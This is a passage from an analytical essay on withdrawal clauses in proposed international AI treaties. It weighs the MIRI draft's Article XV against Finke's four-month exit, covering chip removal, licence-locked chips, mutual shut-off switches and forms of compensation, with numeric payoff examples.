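Removing a state's chips works only if it cannot quickly buy new ones. A state that left without notice would have an option worth 3.8 if a supplier outside the agreement could fill its empty buildings in five months. How well MIRI's clause works therefore depends as much on the other parties' control of chip factories as on its wording.

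It also relies on the state obeying. Under the MIRI draft, a member's chips may stay on its own territory until it leaves, so a government could give notice, expel the inspectors and start training. Suppose it would have the capability after four months unless the other parties stopped it first, and would bear the usual costs of 40 either way. Defiance then makes sense if the others have less than about a 39 per cent chance of stopping it. If the state puts that chance at 25 per cent, the option is still worth about 1.8. Heavy sanctions or war damage would reduce this value further, but a treaty requirement to remove the chips does not by itself bring it quite to zero.

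### Chips that need other parties' permission

Instead of relying on a departing state to hand over its chips, the parties could arrange for the chips to stop working when it leaves. The notes to Article XV describe several ways to do this, none of which the draft itself requires:

- The United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's.
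- Factories could build a lock into every new AI chip, which would run only while several parties kept approving its licence.
- States could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left.

With a licence, each chip might check every month for a fresh approval from the other parties. A member in good standing would receive the approvals, and its chips would work as normal. If it withdrew, the others would stop sending approvals and its chips would stop working at the next check, even though the state still owned them and had the legal right to train on them.

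Licensed chips stop working unless the other parties act. To use a shut-off switch instead, a government would have to send a command to a site in a rival's country, where engineers might already have disconnected the switch. The locks would apply only to new chips, so a state's older chips would keep working until they failed or became too outdated to matter.

Suppose a state's engineers could break the locks within four months if they succeeded at all, and the state incurred the full 40 whether or not they succeeded. The state should try only if it put their chance of success above about 61 per cent. Breakable locks can therefore still remove the option, as long as a government cannot be confident of breaking them in time.

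Shared control would also create a risk for states that stayed in the agreement. Another party could withhold approvals during a trade dispute, and the affected chips might be running hospitals and banks. Negotiators could let a licence continue as long as any one party approved it. That would protect a member from a single hostile government, but it would also let one ally keep a departing state's chips running.

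Mutual shut-off switches carry another risk, because a departing state could also disable the other side's clusters. If both sides used their switches, the one with more chips hidden elsewhere would have the advantage. Both would therefore have a reason to keep a secret reserve, and in a crisis each might fear that the other would use its switch first.

The technology also needs more work. MIRI's list of preparations for an agreement includes research on tamper-resistant chips. Finke hopes that states will build such controls but assumes in his analysis that signatories cannot halt each other's development. In that case a state's main reason to comply is its reputation.

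### Whether leaving should be possible in practice

Finke argues for a usable exit partly because it would help get governments to sign. He expects their views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out. He also thinks they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The exit also protects them if an outsider ignores the cap.

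The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a coalition including the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands to deny chips to everyone else. If a member instead left to keep up with a reckless developer outside the coalition, two developers would be racing. American companies design most AI chips, and a few Korean and American companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Outsiders could not easily replace these suppliers, and their existing chips would eventually break down or become obsolete.

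The coalition would also forbid its citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, and it could block imports of AI services from countries that did not join. As a last resort, it would disable or destroy a dangerous project.

Supporters of a usable exit can reply that the coalition's control of chips may not be enough. The team accepts that better training methods could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take an isolated state many years. Barnett cites estimates that allow for less time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute would reach a frontier that had stopped advancing in a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of sixty, this would take just over one year. An isolated state with few chips would probably improve more slowly. But a member that had given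 up a usable exit would depend on the coalition's export controls, spying and sabotage working every time.

The MIRI draft allows members to respond together to a non-member, since the Executive Council can amend the agreement and could in principle raise the limits. But the Council acts by consensus, so one government could block the change. A state that thought itself in danger might not find this a good substitute for a right it could use alone.

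Another argument for a closed exit is that members fear each other's departure. The drafters worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. If any leading member can restart four months after giving notice, the rest have to plan for it. They will want to keep sites, chips and staff ready, and a small sign that one member is preparing to restart may cause the others to give notice. If a departing state loses its chips, its notice is much less alarming and the others have less reason to leave.

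Finke's warning about violations is the strongest reply to this. In the AI version of the example, once the need has arisen, leaving on four months' notice is worth 25.6, while a successful secret programme is worth 35.6 because it avoids the exit cost. If, as before, discovery wastes the 30 spent on rebuilding and brings penalties of 40, the state prefers secrecy to leaving only when the chance of discovery is below about 9 per cent. If leaving were worth nothing, that threshold would rise to about 34 per cent.

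An agreement that rules out withdrawal therefore needs much better inspection. The MIRI draft provides for a good deal of it, including monitored sites for chips, challenge inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern, and asylum for whistleblowers. Nobody knows whether these measures would detect a third of secret programmes.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsider, and MIRI's version is safe for members only if the coalition can keep outsiders from becoming capable. The better clause therefore depends on how much of the chip supply the members control when they sign. If a capable state were outside the agreement, few governments would accept Article XV, so Finke's clause is the more realistic offer. If the members held nearly all the advanced chips and factories, a four-month exit would mainly give them reasons to fear each other. Negotiators could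 start with Finke's clause and agree to replace it with stricter terms once named countries have joined.

### Compensation for what a state gives up

In the example, a state that could leave with its chips on four months' notice gives up 10.9, and one that would have to surrender them gives up 16. If each values everything else about the agreement at 5, the first would need compensation of at least 5.9 to sign and the second at least 11. Payments based only on the programme a state halts would therefore overpay states that can easily restart it and underpay those that cannot.

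The existing proposals offer little to the states that would give up the most. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving new members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Wealthier members would also give lower-income countries technical help and share their costs. The United States and China would join early and do much of the initial monitoring at their own expense. Their main compensation would be each other's restraint, which ends when the other country leaves and is worth less if leaving is easy. Miotti's proposal obliges the parties only to collaborate in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI reach all countries.

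If some states receive payments, the form of payment matters as well as the amount. The other states could pay a lump sum at signing, pay instalments that stop if the recipient leaves, or provide a benefit that the recipient must repay on leaving. The next table compares these options for a five-year agreement with four months' notice in which the recipient keeps its chips. It assumes that the recipient gains nothing else from the agreement, that any need for the capability arises halfway through, and that money later is worth as much as money now.

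| Form of payment | Total needed for the state to sign | Total needed to keep it from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | 10.9 | no amount is enough |
| Equal instalments that stop on exit | 12.1 | 51.2 |
| Benefit repayable on exit | 13.6 | 25.6 |

All three cost the payers 10.9 on average if the payers offer just enough for the state to sign. The instalments and the repayable benefit have to be larger because the state expects a one-in-five chance of leaving and losing part of them.

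A lump sum gives the state no reason to stay, since it keeps the money if it leaves and could even spend it on restarting. Instalments add to the exit cost, but only half of them remain unpaid when the need arises. The total would have to be 51.2, more than three times what the programme was worth, to outweigh the 25.6 the state would gain by leaving. A repayable benefit could be half as large and still deter the state, because the state risks losing the whole sum. But a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to send money back, so the payers would need to hold the sum, or something of equal value, outside the country. Access to computing clusters abroad is easier to withdraw than money is to recover.

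For the payers, removing the state's ability to restart is cheaper than paying it not to restart. A state that had lost its chips and could not replace them would accept a payment of 16. But it would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped, unlike North Korea, which never received its promised reactors but could restart its old one. Such a state should insist on a lump sum, or on payment as each batch of chips leaves the country. Instalments suit a state that can still withdraw and restart, since each side can stop if the other does.

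Article XV falls between these cases, because a member keeps its chips until it leaves. The payers could reasonably hold back some of the 16, because the state might defy the clause and restart its programme. The harder the chips are to use without permission, the more of the money the state could fairly demand at signing.

Paying in instalments also encourages repeated threats to leave, because a government can give notice, demand more money and then revoke the notice. The other parties could permanently withhold the payments due while a notice is pending, but if payments total 12.1 over five years, a four-month bluff would lose the state only 0.8. Fixing the payment schedule for the whole term would help more, as would requiring a minimum interval between notices. Neither would work if the payers were frightened enough to renegotiate anyway.

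If compensation matches the value surrendered, governments that expect payment may also build data centres before signing to increase their claim. Negotiators could discourage this by basing payments on chips installed before a date earlier than the start of talks. They would need reliable records of where the chips were on that date, and a state that had hidden some of its chips would have to choose between declaring them for payment and keeping them as a secret reserve.
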